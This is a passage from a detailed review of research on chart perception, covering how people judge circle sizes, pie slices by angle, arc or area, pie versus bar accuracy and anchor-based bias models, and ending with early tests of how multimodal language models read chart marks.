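A visible reference raised the exponent whatever its size within the range. The researchers rejected several explanations for this. One was that the reference made people less likely to avoid extreme answers. That would raise the exponent when people give numbers and lower it when they adjust a circle to match a number, but the exponent rose in both tasks. The effect also remained after the researchers corrected for the influence of the previous circle on the next answer.

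Chart readers can usually see both circles at once, so the higher exponents are the relevant ones. Macmillan and colleagues concluded that people see map symbols nearly in proportion to their real size, and they questioned a proposal to enlarge symbols to compensate. This somewhat overstates their results, because only the medium reference gave an exponent close to 1. With an exponent of 0.80, a circle four times as large looks only about three times as large.

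The exponent also tends to fall as the range of sizes widens. In studies of circles from the Teghtsoonians' laboratory, it was 0.81 when the largest circle had 4.7 times the area of the smallest, 0.76 at 81 times and 0.69 at 1,000 times. Poulton found the same tendency across 21 of Stevens's sensory scales, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between stimulus range and exponent. Stevens's squares covered a range of 188 to 1 and his lines only 28 to 1, so some of the gap between 0.70 for area and 1.00 for length may come from the choice of stimuli. Poulton doubted that the exponents predict much outside the experiments that produced them.

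### One exponent for many people

An average exponent can combine people who judge size in different ways. In Macmillan and colleagues' first experiment, eight students who could see the reference and received ordinary instructions had a mean exponent of 0.73. The four who judged a linear dimension averaged 0.58, and the four who compared areas averaged 0.88. With these exponents, a circle with four times the area looks 2.2 times as large to the first group and 3.4 times as large to the second. The mean exponent gives 2.8, which is wrong for both groups.

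Each group had only four people, but chance is unlikely to explain the 0.30 difference between their exponents. Given how much individual answers vary, eleven judgements are enough to estimate one person's exponent to within about 0.04. The difference probably has more to do with what people take "size" to mean than with their eyesight. Populations also seem to differ in how they interpret the word. Of Teghtsoonian's participants, 24% had exponents below 0.65, compared with 44% of the Brooklyn College students.

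Excluding participants also changes the average. The exponents of 0.80 to 0.97 with a visible reference come from students who were told to imagine fitting one circle into another, and the researchers excluded those who still judged a linear dimension. Readers of a bubble chart get no such instructions, and an average across them would include those who compare widths.

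## Do people read a pie chart by angle, arc length or area?

Experiments have not settled which feature of a slice people read. According to most books on charts, it is the angle at the centre. Tests since 2016 provide evidence against this, and the most direct one favours area. In an ordinary pie, a slice's angle, arc and area all indicate the same proportion, so researchers can only separate the cues by altering the chart, and people are then no longer reading an ordinary pie.

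The answer matters to designers. If readers judge by angle, a donut chart should be hard to read, because the hole hides the angle. A slice that extends beyond the rim shouldn't mislead them, because its angle is unchanged. If readers judge by arc length or area, the donut should be fine and the extended slice should mislead them.

### Where the belief in angle comes from

The belief that people read pie charts by angle came before any test of it. Willard Brinton's 1914 handbook implied it, and early critics used it against the chart. One of them, quoted in the essay *In a sense, it might be construed as an insult*, complained that the eye "is not naturally skilled in comparing angles". The statistician Walter Crosby Eells replied in 1926 that such criticisms were "purely matters of opinion" and ran an experiment. He had about 100 psychology students read percentages off pies and bars, and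 asked them whether they had used the area, central angle, arc or chord to read the pies.

Later accounts disagree about what the students answered. Kosara (2016), in *An Empire Built On Sand*, writes that just over half named the central angle and that the field came to treat this as an established fact. But Skau and Kosara (2016) report 51% for arc length, 25% for area, 23% for angle and 1% for the chord, although later in their paper they too write that Eells's readers favoured angle. A Washington Post graphics editor who summarised Eells in the 2016 talk *39 studies about human perception in 30 minutes* also says that half used the outer arc. The arc version is more likely to be right, because it has a full breakdown and a separate reader of Eells also reports it. If so, the data cited as evidence for angle never supported it.

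Whichever version is correct, the students' answers are weak evidence. People often can't tell how they made a quick visual judgement, and may pick the explanation that sounds most sensible. Macmillan and colleagues could compare what students said about how they judged circles with those students' exponents, but an ordinary pie allows no such check. The answers also vary between groups. When Skau and Kosara asked their own participants a similar question, far more named area than anything else.

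### Charts that show one cue at a time

Skau and Kosara tried to settle the matter by taking the pie apart. They drew six kinds of chart, each with one blue part and the rest in light grey:

- an ordinary pie and an ordinary donut;
- a thin arc with no filled area and no angle;
- two straight lines meeting at an angle, without a disc, and a version of this with the meeting point removed, as in a donut;
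- a disc that fills up as the value grows, which keeps the area correct but has no central angle, and whose outer edge is not proportional to the value.

Skau and Kosara recruited 102 people online and analysed the answers of 92. After a tutorial on the unusual charts, each person judged eight charts of every kind, with values between 3% and 97%. They rotated each chart by a random amount so that the edges would rarely line up with the quarters of the circle.

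| Chart | Log score | Typical miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Pie | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| Arc only | 1.29 | 2.3 |
| Area only | 1.31 | 2.3 |
| Angle only, lines meeting | 1.97 | 3.8 |
| Angle only, centre removed | 2.28 | 4.7 |

People's errors were about twice as large when they saw only the angle as when they saw the whole pie. With only the arc or the area, they were almost as accurate as with the whole pie, though most of them had never seen such charts before. Skau and Kosara conclude that angle is the least important cue.

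The angle-only chart may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to angle. It consists of two lines and some small arrows that mark which side to judge. About 10% of answers on these charts were for the wrong side, compared with about 3% on the others. If more than half of a participant's answers were closer to the value of the opposite part, Skau and Kosara subtracted all of that participant's answers from 100. They did this for 16 participants but left occasional reversals in the data.

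However, reversals can't explain the whole 0.67 gap between the angle chart and the arc chart. Over the range of values in the study, a reversed answer has a log score of about 5, nearly 4 units worse than a typical answer on the arc chart. Even if Skau and Kosara had corrected no reversals, the extra 7% would have raised the average by only about 0.3.

A more serious problem is that participants had to estimate what percentage of the whole the marked part represented, but the angle chart does not show a whole. The reader has to imagine the full turn around the point, whereas the arc and area charts show the remainder in grey. Skau and Kosara acknowledge that they can't tell whether the chart's design or the angle cue caused the poor results. The experiment is good evidence that people can read a pie without its angle, but weaker evidence that they ignore the angle when it is there.

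The scores also conflict with Skau and Kosara's expectation, because every partial chart was worse than the full pie. They had reasoned that a person uses one cue at a time, so the chart with that cue alone should be about as good as the full pie. Either the unfamiliar designs made people less accurate or people combine cues.

Participants who said they used angle did better on the angle charts than those who named arc or area, and equally well on the other charts. Some readers may therefore be able to use angle, and switch to arc or area when it is missing.

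### Donuts and where people look

Donut charts are an easier test because people have seen them before. Skau and Kosara ran a second study in which the radius of the hole was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 97% of the chart's radius. They analysed answers from 93 people, who each judged ten charts of each hole size. The typical error was between 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points for holes up to 80%, with no trend, and 2.8 points for the 97% hole.

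A ring with a 97% hole covers only 6% of the disc and is in effect a curved line, so readers have little to judge by except arc length. Skau and Kosara conclude from the good results for thin rings that arc length may be the most important cue. The same data can also support area, because people became less accurate once the ring was too thin to show much area.

Cai, Efstathiou and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of the Effect of Donut Chart Parameters on Proportion Estimation*, confirmed the result about holes with different people and a different set-up, an iPad in a laboratory. The size of the hole made no difference except in the thinnest ring. Changing the radius of the whole donut from 1.6 cm to 4.4 cm also had no significant effect on accuracy. Since a slice's absolute length and area change a great deal between those sizes, readers must be comparing the slice with the rest of the chart.

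One result from Cai and colleagues does favour angle. People's estimates became more accurate when the centre of the donut was marked. The mark may have helped them imagine the angle, but it may also have made it easier to see where the quarters of the ring lie.

In *Dissecting Pie Charts*, Siirtola, Räihä and colleagues (2019) tracked the gaze of 27 participants as they named the slices of 64 charts aloud from largest to smallest. The charts had four to seven slices and were either full pies or donuts with a hole of 25, 50 or 75% of the radius. Accuracy and speed hardly differed between the designs. Participants made 142 errors with pies and between 130 and 137 with each type of donut, and took about ten seconds per chart with all of them. The donut with the 50% hole was slightly better on both measures, but not significantly.

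On the full pie, people's gaze spread over the whole slice. On average it was 58% of the radius from the centre, compared with 78% for the donut with the largest hole. Siirtola and colleagues conclude that people use angle, area and arc length almost equally, relying slightly more on area in the pie.

It is hard to infer from gaze position which cue a reader is using, because someone can look at the middle of a slice and still see the angle at its tip from the corner of the eye. The average distance from the centre can also mislead, because most of a disc's area lies near its rim. A gaze spread evenly over the whole pie would average 67% of the radius from the centre. These readers looked closer to the centre than that, even though some of their glances went to labels outside the rim. This is partly because each trial began with a dot in the centre of the screen. The task was also different,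 since ranking slices does not require estimating a percentage. Individuals differed widely too. With donut charts, one participant's gaze centred near the inner edge of the ring and another's on the outer arc.

### Pies whose cues disagree

Researchers can also make the cues contradict each other and see which one people's answers match. Kosara and Skau (2016), in *Judgment Error in Pie Chart Variations*, did this with four designs they had found in published infographics: an exploded pie, with one slice moved away from the centre without changing its shape; a pie whose blue slice had a larger radius than the rest; a pie cut into a square; and a pie cut into a tall ellipse. All four kept the central angle correct, and all but the exploded pie distorted arc and area. They kept data from 107 participants, who each judged 60 charts.

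| Chart | Arc and area match the value | Log score | Typical miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pie | Yes | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| Exploded pie | Yes | 1.24 | 2.2 |
| Enlarged slice | No | 1.34 | 2.4 |
| Square | No | 1.49 | 2.7 |
| Ellipse | No | 1.57 | 2.8 |

Kosara and Skau argue that if people read pies by angle, all five charts should have had the same error. This goes a little too far, because a reader who relies on angle could still find a square pie distracting. The evidence against exploded pies is thin, since the exploded pie's error score is only 0.09 above the ordinary pie's and the 95% confidence intervals, about 0.1 either way, overlap heavily. Kosara and Skau nevertheless treat the difference as real and suggest that the white gap makes the total area harder to see. People clearly made larger errors with the ellipse and the square, though by less than one percentage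 point.

The enlarged slice is the most informative of the five because the cues predict a bias in a particular direction. The slice had a radius of 175 pixels and the rest of the pie 155, which gave it 28% more area and 13% more arc length than its value called for. People overestimated it over almost the whole range of values. Kosara and Skau describe the overestimate as "a factor of 1.6", but this must mean 1.6 percentage points. A factor of 1.6 would turn a 50% slice into 80%, an error far larger than the typical 2.4 points.

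A reader who judged the slice's share by angle would not overestimate it. Averaged over all values, a reader who judged by its share of the total area would overestimate it by about 4 points, and one who judged by its share of the outer edge would overestimate it by about 2 points. The observed bias of 1.6 points is closest to the prediction for arc length. The shift is somewhat larger when measured against the ordinary pie, which people slightly underestimated. A mixture of cues would fit just as well as arc length, but angle alone would not.

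However, when Kosara and Skau fitted people's answers on all five charts to each cue, angle explained 88% of the variation, arc length 87% and area 83%. They consider these differences too small to show which cue people use, because the charts were only mildly distorted and the three cues predicted similar answers. On every chart, people also overestimated small slices and underestimated large ones. We would expect this if they judged area, which people tend to compress, but also if they avoided extreme answers.

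### Tilted pies

The predictions differ far more for a 3D pie tilted away from the viewer. Kosara used tilted pies for this reason in *Evidence for Area as the Primary Visual Cue in Pie Charts* (2019).

A round pie seen from only 15 degrees above the table appears as an ellipse about a quarter as tall as it is wide. If the drawing has no perspective, with distant parts drawn at the same scale as near ones, every slice and the whole pie lose about three quarters of their area, so each slice's share of the area stays the same.

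Tilting a pie changes the angles of its slices on the screen. A 30-degree slice is 8.3% of the pie. If it points towards the viewer, it keeps its width but loses three quarters of its length, so its angle on the screen grows to 92 degrees, and someone judging by angle would answer 26%. If it points sideways, it loses width instead, its angle shrinks to 8 degrees, and the answer would be 2%. Someone judging by area would answer 8.3% in both cases.

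Eighty people recruited online each judged 90 two-slice pies. Kosara showed the pies flat and from 60, 30 and 15 degrees, turned them in different directions, and gave some of them a visible thickness. Participants answered by dragging a handle on a flat pie next to the tilted one until both seemed to show the same value, instead of typing a number, so they could not round to multiples of five.

For each of the 7,200 answers, Kosara calculated what someone would have answered if they had perfectly read the area, the angle on the screen or the arc on the screen, then measured how far the actual answer was from each prediction.

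| Cue | Average gap, main study | Average gap, pilot study with typed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Angle on the screen | 4.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Arc on the screen | 5.9 points | 6.8 points |

Area predicted people's answers most closely in both studies, and it also came first on the measure of fit that Kosara had committed to before collecting the data. These averages include the flat pies, where all three cues make the same prediction. The clearest evidence comes from the extreme tilt of 15 degrees, where the answers showed none of the large swings with direction that angle and arc length predict.

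Arc length's last place looks like an artefact, though. Kosara writes that at 15 degrees the arc of a 30-degree slice varies between a tenth of its normal value and four times normal, depending on direction. This can't be right, because the tilt shortens lines by at most a factor of four. The slice's share of the outline varies between about 0.4 and 1.4 times its normal value. Applying the tilt twice, first to the angle and then to the arc it spans, gives the published figures almost exactly. If Kosara used the same calculation for the fit, arc length should have scored better.

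Even with the corrected arc, the results do not support the idea that people read arcs alone. At 15 degrees, a quarter slice would take up about 33% of the outline when it points towards the viewer and 17% when it points sideways. People who read only the arc would overestimate the slice by about 8 points in the first position and underestimate it by about 8 in the second, but the answers show no such pattern.

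The result for area has a different weakness. Tilting a pie doesn't change a slice's share of the area, so the area prediction is the correct answer, and it will fit best if people are accurate for any reason. The most plausible alternative explanation, which Kosara raises, is that people mentally turn the tilted pie back into a flat one and then read any cue. The matching task may have encouraged this, since it placed a flat pie next to the tilted one. But area also fit best in the pilot, where people typed numbers instead.

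Kosara gives three reasons to doubt that people mentally turn a tilted pie flat before reading it. People judge depth poorly. Showing the pie's thickness, which should have helped them see the tilt, made no difference. They also tended to underestimate slices that pointed towards them. Someone who had recovered the flat pie should be equally accurate in every direction, but someone who judged the area and then corrected for perspective that wasn't there would make this error. The bias was only a fraction of a percentage point, however, so it is weak evidence. Kosara calls the study "not conclusive" and asks for further experiments. According to Cai and colleagues, Spence and Lewandowsky suggested in 1991 that people probably pay no attention to area.

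The two experiments with distorted pies are also hard to explain if people rely on area alone. In the tilted pies, area always matched the true value, and people's answers were within about 2 points of it. In the pie with the enlarged slice, angle matched the true value but area did not, and people's answers shifted only part of the way towards the value implied by area. In both experiments, their answers were closer to the true value than if they had followed a single misleading cue. Readers may weigh several cues and discount one that disagrees with the others, or they may mentally correct for the distortion.

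## When is a pie chart read as accurately as a bar chart?

People read a pie chart as accurately as a bar chart when they judge what share of the whole a slice represents, but less accurately when they compare slices with one another. Cleveland and McGill asked only for comparisons between slices, so their finding that errors are about twice as large on pies is weak evidence of how well people judge shares of the whole.

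The answer also depends on the type of bar chart. Simple bars stand side by side, while a divided (or stacked) bar lays the parts end to end, so the full bar shows the total, as the full circle does in a pie. People who argue about pie charts often confuse the two types, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

### The first experiments

The students Eells tested in 1926 judged shares of the whole more accurately from pies than from divided bars. Later accounts agree on this but differ on speed. Spence writes that the students were also quicker with pies, while Siirtola and colleagues write that they were about equally quick with both.

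Von Huhn objected to this result in 1927, according to Siirtola and colleagues. He argued that people use these charts only for relative judgements, not absolute ones, and that Eells had removed the scales and labels that real charts have. Croxton and Stryker tried to settle the dispute the same year by asking more than 800 people to judge the parts of various circles and bars. They found neither chart better overall, and their advice, according to Skau and Kosara, depended on the number of slices and the values shown.

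Spence considers these early studies uneven in quality and too inconclusive to overturn Eells's findings. Two studies in the 1950s found that pies were no worse than divided bars for simple proportions. Even so, in a widely read 1977 review, Macdonald-Ross declared the bar chart superior based on the same uneven literature.

### Shares and comparisons

For *An Information-Processing Analysis of Graph Perception* (1987), Simkin and Hastie had people make both kinds of judgement with the same three kinds of chart.

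| Judgement | Most accurate | Intermediate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part compared with another | Simple bars | Divided bar | Pie |
| One part as a share of the whole | Simple bars and pie, about equal | – | Divided bar |

The top row agrees with the 1984 result. In the bottom row the pie moves from last place to joint first.

Simkin and Hastie explained the change with a few mental operations. In anchoring, the reader picks part of the image as a standard. In scanning, the reader sweeps across a distance to judge its size. In projection, the reader extends an imaginary line from one point of the image to another. Readers can also mentally superimpose one mark on another and detect a difference between them.

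In the smartphone pie, A has 40% and B has 30%. To judge B's share of the whole, a reader can anchor on a quarter of the circle, project its edge into B's slice, and scan the remaining sliver, which is only 5% of the pie. To judge B as a percentage of A, the reader has no such anchor and must first mentally rotate one slice onto the other. This comparison is much easier on a simple bar chart, where a horizontal line projected from the top of B meets A at three quarters of its height.

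Ranking slices by size also requires comparing them, and people do it badly with pie charts. In *The Cost of Pie Charts*, Siirtola (2019) had 28 students rank the parts of pie charts, divided bars and tables of numbers from largest to smallest.

| Display | Wrong answers out of 448 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Divided bar | 58 | 9.5 seconds |
| Pie | 130 | 11.4 seconds |
| Table of numbers | 18 | 12.5 seconds |

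Nearly all of the pie's extra errors came from charts with similar values. When the smallest difference between parts was 6% or 10%, the students made 108 errors with pies and 40 with bars. When it was 14% or 18%, they made 22 errors with pies and 18 with bars. The divided bar shows the whole, as a pie does, so showing the whole can't explain the difference in errors. The students liked the pies slightly more, but those who named the bar as the more effective chart outnumbered those who named the pie two to one.

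Heer and Bostock found little difference between pies and stacked segments when people estimated ratios, so ranking nearly equal parts seems to be a particular weakness of pies.

### Adding slices and following changes

In *Displaying proportions and percentages* (1991), Spence and Lewandowsky compared pie and bar charts on tasks closer to everyday use. They report that people did about equally well with both, slightly better with pies on complicated judgements, and better with either chart than with a table.

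One complicated judgement was whether A and B together were larger than C and D together. If A and B are neighbours in a pie, they form one larger slice, and the reader only has to see whether it covers more than half the circle. With simple bars, the reader has to mentally stack each pair before comparing the totals.

Stephen Few, a consultant who has long argued against pies, reads these results differently. In his Perceptual Edge essay *A Pie in the Face for Information Visualization Research*, he writes that bars beat pies on every task except comparing sums, even though the bars lacked the scales that bar charts normally have. The two accounts are compatible if the bars' leads were small. Few's complaint about the missing scales is harder to answer, and von Huhn made the same one in 1927.

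Few adds that a pie has an implied scale from 0 to 100% around its rim, and that designers never print it because it doesn't help. But Spence describes an 1805 pie chart by Playfair, showing land areas in the United States, with ticks around the edge at roughly every 5%.

Hollands and Spence separated judgements of proportion from judgements of change. According to Kosara (2019), in *The Impact of Distribution and Chart Type on Part-to-Whole Comparisons*, their 1992 experiments found pies better than bar charts and line charts for proportions, which they attributed to pies showing proportions more directly. A simple bar chart without a scale does not show the total, so the reader has to add up the bars. A reference bar for 100% solves that problem, but Spence notes that some bars will then be further from it than others.

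A pie chart is a poor choice for showing change over time. Spence points out that the designer needs several pies, and the reader has to spot small differences between them. If a company's share grows from 20% to 23%, its slice widens from 72 to about 83 degrees. The two slices are in separate circles and probably start at different positions, because the other shares have changed as well. A line chart shows the same change as a rising line. Some designers also make each pie's area proportional to that year's total, which makes the comparison even harder.

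### Why quarters and halves help

The anchors that Simkin and Hastie proposed explain much of why people read shares well from pie charts. Spence counts at least five natural anchors in a pie (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), but two or at most three in a divided bar (0, 100 and perhaps 50%). A simple bar chart without a scale or reference bar has none.

According to *A Componential Model of Human Interaction with Graphs. V*, people judge a slice's share by choosing 25%, 50% or 75% as a mental anchor, aligning it with the slice's position around the pie, and then adjusting it until it matches the slice.

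Anchors reduce errors because the reader has to estimate only the difference between the slice and the anchor. Suppose a reader's visual estimates are off by 20%. With a quarter of the pie as the anchor, a 28% slice leaves 3 points to estimate, so the error is 0.6 points. A 37% slice leaves 12 points, so the error is 2.4 points. Without an anchor, the same reader would misjudge the 28% slice by 5.6 points.

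Bailey and Gleicher (2025) tested this by varying the target slice's value and alignment. Its value was exactly 25% or 50%, within 4 percentage points of either, or further away. For alignment, the slice started or ended at a scale marker, close to one, or further away. Sixty people each judged 96 charts, half pies and half divided bars, all with seven parts and a target between 15% and 55%.

In the statistical model that Bailey and Gleicher fitted, errors were very roughly 1.9 times as large for other values as for exactly 25% and 50%. They were about 1.4 times as large for slices that did not start or end at a marker as for slices that did. Both figures assume that the published coefficients compare the two conditions directly. Errors also grew with distance from an anchor and from a marker. People took roughly a tenth longer over values that weren't anchors.

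The type of chart made no significant difference, although Bailey and Gleicher had predicted that pies would do better because of their natural anchors. The divided bars in their study had scale markings, which gave readers anchors too. The gap Simkin and Hastie found between pies and divided bars may therefore come from the bar's missing scale marks rather than its shape. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the charts are equal. Bailey and Gleicher also replaced 22 participants, mainly for large errors, under an exclusion rule set in advance, so the result applies to fairly competent readers.

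Rounding could produce a false anchor effect. Someone who answers only in multiples of five will be exactly right on 25% and 50% without seeing anything special about them. Bailey and Gleicher corrected for the distance to the nearest ten, which doesn't properly account for rounding to fives, since 25 is as far from a multiple of ten as a number can be. But rounding can't explain why values near an anchor were also easier. The anchors are the only multiples of five from 21 to 29 and from 46 to 54, while the values further away include 15, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 55, so rounding would have made the values further away easier instead.

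### A formula for the bias

Anchors also affect the direction of people's errors. In 1990 Spence adapted Stevens's power law from single sizes to shares, in *Visual Psychophysics of Simple Graphical Elements*. The model treats a slice and the rest of the pie as two separate sizes. If p is the slice's true share, the reader perceives the slice as k × p^b and the rest as k × (1 − p)^b, where b is the exponent. The reader then answers with the slice's share of the two perceived sizes added together. The constant k cancels out:

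estimate = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

Patalano, Kayton and Barth (2023) give the formula in this form in *Modeling the left digit effect in adult number line estimation*. Its estimates are exact at 0, 50 and 100%. When b is below 1, they are too high for shares below 50% and too low for shares above 50%.

Hollands and Dyre extended the formula in 2000 to readers who use more anchors, and called the result the cyclical power model. It applies the same curve separately within each interval between neighbouring anchors. For a share between a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U, the calculation first finds how far along the interval the share lies, then applies the formula, then converts the answer back:

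q = (p − L) / (U − L)

estimate = L + (U − L) × q^b / (q^b + (1 − q)^b)

With an exponent of 0.7, a reader whose only anchors are 0 and 100% would estimate a 10% slice as 0.1^0.7 / (0.1^0.7 + 0.9^0.7) = 0.200 / 1.128, or 17.7%. If the reader also uses 50% as an anchor, the slice lies one fifth of the way from 0 to 50%. The formula turns 0.2 into 0.275, so the estimate is 0.275 × 50, or 13.7%. If the reader adds anchors at 25% and 75%, the slice lies two fifths of the way from 0 to 25%. The formula turns 0.4 into 0.430, so the estimate is 10.7%.

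| True share | Anchors at 0 and 100% | Half added | Quarters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model is cyclical because overestimates and underestimates alternate from one anchor to the next. Halving the intervals between anchors halves the largest possible bias, from 7.9 points with anchors only at the ends to 4.0 with another at the half and 2.0 with anchors at every quarter. A reader with five anchors is therefore much less biased than a reader with two, even if both have the same exponent. In the model, this is why a pie is read more accurately than an unmarked divided bar.

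With b below 1, every estimate moves away from the nearest anchor. A reader who uses the half as an anchor, for instance, sees 40% as 36%. *No Mark is an Island* (McColeman, Harrison and colleagues) found a similar bias when people saw a value in a stacked bar and redrew it on the next screen. The redrawn values were shifted away from the 50% point, where there was no visible line. This task involves memory as well as perception, so the result doesn't show that people misread the bar while looking at it.

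An exponent of 0.7 probably exaggerates the error. The exponents Spence reported in 1990 were close to 1 for lines, bars, pie slices and even drawings of solid objects. With an exponent of 0.9, a reader whose only reference points were 0% and 100% would judge a 10% slice to be 12.2%.

The formula also describes only bias, so it doesn't fully explain why values near a quarter are easy to read. With quarters as anchors and an exponent of 0.7, the predicted bias is largest about 3.5 points from an anchor, at values such as 21.5% and 28.5%. Yet Bailey and Gleicher found more accurate answers in that region than further away, probably because answers scatter less when the reader has only a small difference to estimate.

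Patalano and colleagues used the model for a task without angles or areas, in which sixty adults placed each number from 0 to 100 on a line marked only at its ends. Earlier studies of this task had found the same waves of overestimates and underestimates, which suggests that the pattern comes from relating a part to a whole rather than from misperceiving a particular shape. In those studies, some people's placements fitted one cycle and others' fitted two, as if only the second group had used the midpoint. The two groups also tended to have exponents on opposite sides of 1, and nobody has explained why.

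This variety makes the model harder to test. Researchers usually infer the number of anchors from the same answers the model is supposed to explain, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding marks to a chart tests the model more directly.

### Added marks and unusual charts

Redmond (2019), in *Visual Cues in Estimation of Part-To-Whole Comparisons*, compared pies and bars as part of a partial replication of Eells. He showed 316 people online charts with two parts and asked for the value of the darker part, which was 8, 22, 28, 33 or 44%. On charts without marks, the average error was 1.8 percentage points for pies and 2.3 for bars.

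Marks at the quarters did not significantly change how accurately people read pies or bars. The anchor explanation fits the result for pies, where readers would already see the quarters, but it also implies that the marks should have helped with bars. Redmond suggests that readers may already imagine the quarters on a bar too, but then something else must explain why people read pies more accurately than unmarked bars. Marks at every tenth did make people significantly more accurate with bars, and a full scale alongside the bar helped even more. This supports Few's claim that people need the scale to read a bar chart as accurately as they can.

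The pie's lead of 0.6 points might have been smaller if Redmond had kept the answers he removed as outliers. He discarded 23 of the 250 answers for plain pies, 10 of them for the 8% slice, but only 10 of the 250 for plain bars.

Kosara's 2019 study compared pies with more charts and used less convenient values. It analysed answers from 75 people who judged shares in pies, divided bars, treemaps and two unusual circular designs, each with five parts. Some questions were about the largest part, which ranged from 39% to 79%, and the rest were about the middle part, which ranged from 2% to 26%.

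The pie and the divided bar did not differ significantly on either question. People judged the largest part more accurately with one of the unusual designs, in which discs of equal size slide over one another, than with the pie, and less accurately with the treemap. Kosara calls the treemap's deficit significant, but the published statistic (t = 2.41) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, which is above his threshold of 0.0125, adjusted for several comparisons. The evidence that treemaps are worse than pies for shares is therefore suggestive at best. For the middle part, he found no significant difference between the pie and any other chart.

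People in this study underestimated the largest parts and overestimated the middle ones, as the formula predicts for an exponent below 1. A simpler explanation is that some people answered for the wrong part. Someone who gives the value of the largest part when asked about the middle one overestimates, and someone who makes the opposite mistake underestimates, so these mistakes would create the same pattern. About 13% of answers seemed to be for the wrong part. Kosara removed the five people who made this mistake most often but apparently kept the rest of these answers.

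A chart that shows a part inside its whole can still be hard to read. In a companion study, *Circular Part-to-Whole Charts Using the Area Visual Cue*, Kosara tested several ways of filling part of a circle. One design did about as well as the pie. Shapes centred in the circle led to much larger errors, even when the same shape had done better off-centre.

### The advice to avoid pies altogether

Prominent experts have told designers not to use pie charts at all. Edward Tufte, an influential writer on statistical graphics, wrote in 1983 that the only thing worse than one pie chart is several. According to Redmond, he thinks a table is almost always better. Fabri's *The History and Data Encoding of Pie and Donut Charts* reports that the statistician John Tukey believed another type of chart can always show the same data better.

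The experiments support Tufte's objection to using several pies. Even Spence, who otherwise defends the pie, rejects it for following a share across a row of circles. The experiments only partly support Tufte's preference for tables. Siirtola's students made far fewer mistakes ranking the parts with a table than with a pie, though they took about a second longer. Spence and Lewandowsky's participants made everyday judgements of proportion better with a pie or bar chart than with a table. Readers who need to know that a share is 31% and not 30% should still have a table, because it gives the exact number.

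Tukey's claim is harder to refute, because it allows the critic to choose any alternative. For a single share, Redmond's results make a bar a good candidate, but only if the designer adds a full scale. An unmarked divided bar, which designers often recommend as a replacement, was worse than the pie for judging shares in studies from 1926 and 1987 and in Redmond's study, and no study covered here found it clearly better for that purpose. *39 studies about human perception in 30 minutes*, a talk reviewing this literature, likewise identifies five studies that justified pies for proportions and none that ruled them out for that purpose in all cases.

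Spence thinks much of the criticism comes from people who wanted the pie to do more than show how a part relates to its whole. Critics can reply, as von Huhn did in 1927, that readers do want more. Siirtola and colleagues also regard comparing slices as the usual use of a pie, and they call it unnatural to ask people what percentage a slice represents. Simkin and Hastie are among the few who collected evidence on this point. They found that people generally expect each type of chart to carry a certain kind of message, and used those expectations to predict correctly which chart would suit which judgement.

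## Do multimodal language models find angles and areas harder than lengths?

Models from 2024 often did worse with areas than with bars, and sometimes did worse with pie slices than with bars. In the newest controlled test, from October 2026, GPT-5.5 judged lengths, areas and angles with almost no bias, making its smallest errors on lengths and its largest on angles. The older results look more like human results, but much of the similarity depends on how the researchers labelled the marks, scored the answers or asked for a value.

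If a model made the same mistakes as people, a designer could test a chart on the model before showing it to readers. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2024) compare models with people for this reason in *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models*. A model that read every chart perfectly would not help the designer, because it would do equally well on all of them.

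### Saying which mark is smaller

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on copies of seven kinds of chart that Heer and Bostock had shown to people: five arrangements of plain and stacked bars, a pie, and a pair of circles. Guo's team drew 45 images of each kind, one for every possible pair from a set of ten values, with the smaller mark between 18% and 83% of the larger. The two marks were blue and yellow and labeled A and B. The model had to answer the usual two questions, which mark is smaller and what percentage it is of the larger.

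The model seemed to follow the human order of difficulty. Guo and colleagues ranked the seven charts by how often the model picked the right mark, and again by the size of people's errors in Heer and Bostock's experiment. With the shortest prompt, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What the model compared | Short prompt | Prompt that named the colours and asked for reasons | Same long prompt, letters A and B swapped |
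|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring bars | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Bottom segments of two stacked bars | 89% | 91% | 78% |
| Bars in separate groups | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Top segments of two stacked bars | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Two segments of one stacked bar | 69% | 73% | 58% |
| Pie slices | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| Circles | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| *Rank correlation with people* | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The correlation of 0.90 compares answers to two different questions. For the model it uses the share of correct choices between two marks, and for people it uses the error in their percentage estimates. Guo and colleagues also scored the model's percentage estimates with the same formula as people's and found no statistically significant difference between the seven charts, so this like-for-like comparison did not reproduce the human order. The study could have missed a real order, since it had only 45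 images per chart and the model's estimates were very uncertain.

We can also learn little about angle and length from the correlation. Most of the agreement in the first column comes from the gap between marks on a shared baseline and all other marks. The scores were 75% for the pie and 74% and 69% for the two kinds of stacked segment, a spread of about three images out of 45. People also read angles and stacked lengths about equally well in Heer and Bostock's charts, but a tie between two noisy scores is weak evidence that models and people share a weakness.

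The circle row is the most informative. With the long prompt, the model correctly chose the smaller circle 73% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. When the researchers swapped the letters, it was correct 98% of the time. A model that couldn't see the difference between two areas would not gain 25 points from a change of letters, so the lower score more likely came from a lean towards one answer when the model was unsure than from trouble judging area. If the smaller circle had the disfavoured letter more often before the swap, this bias would have lowered accuracy then and raised it afterwards.

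Colour also mattered. When Guo and colleagues coloured all the bars and slices instead of only the two in question, the model's rank correlation with people fell to between 0.07 and 0.39, depending on the prompt. When they removed the colour, its overall accuracy was between 47% and 51%, no better than chance, presumably because it could no longer tell which marks the question was about. Neither change affects the size of any mark, so these failures come from finding the marks, not from judging them.

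### Pies against bars, with two different rulers

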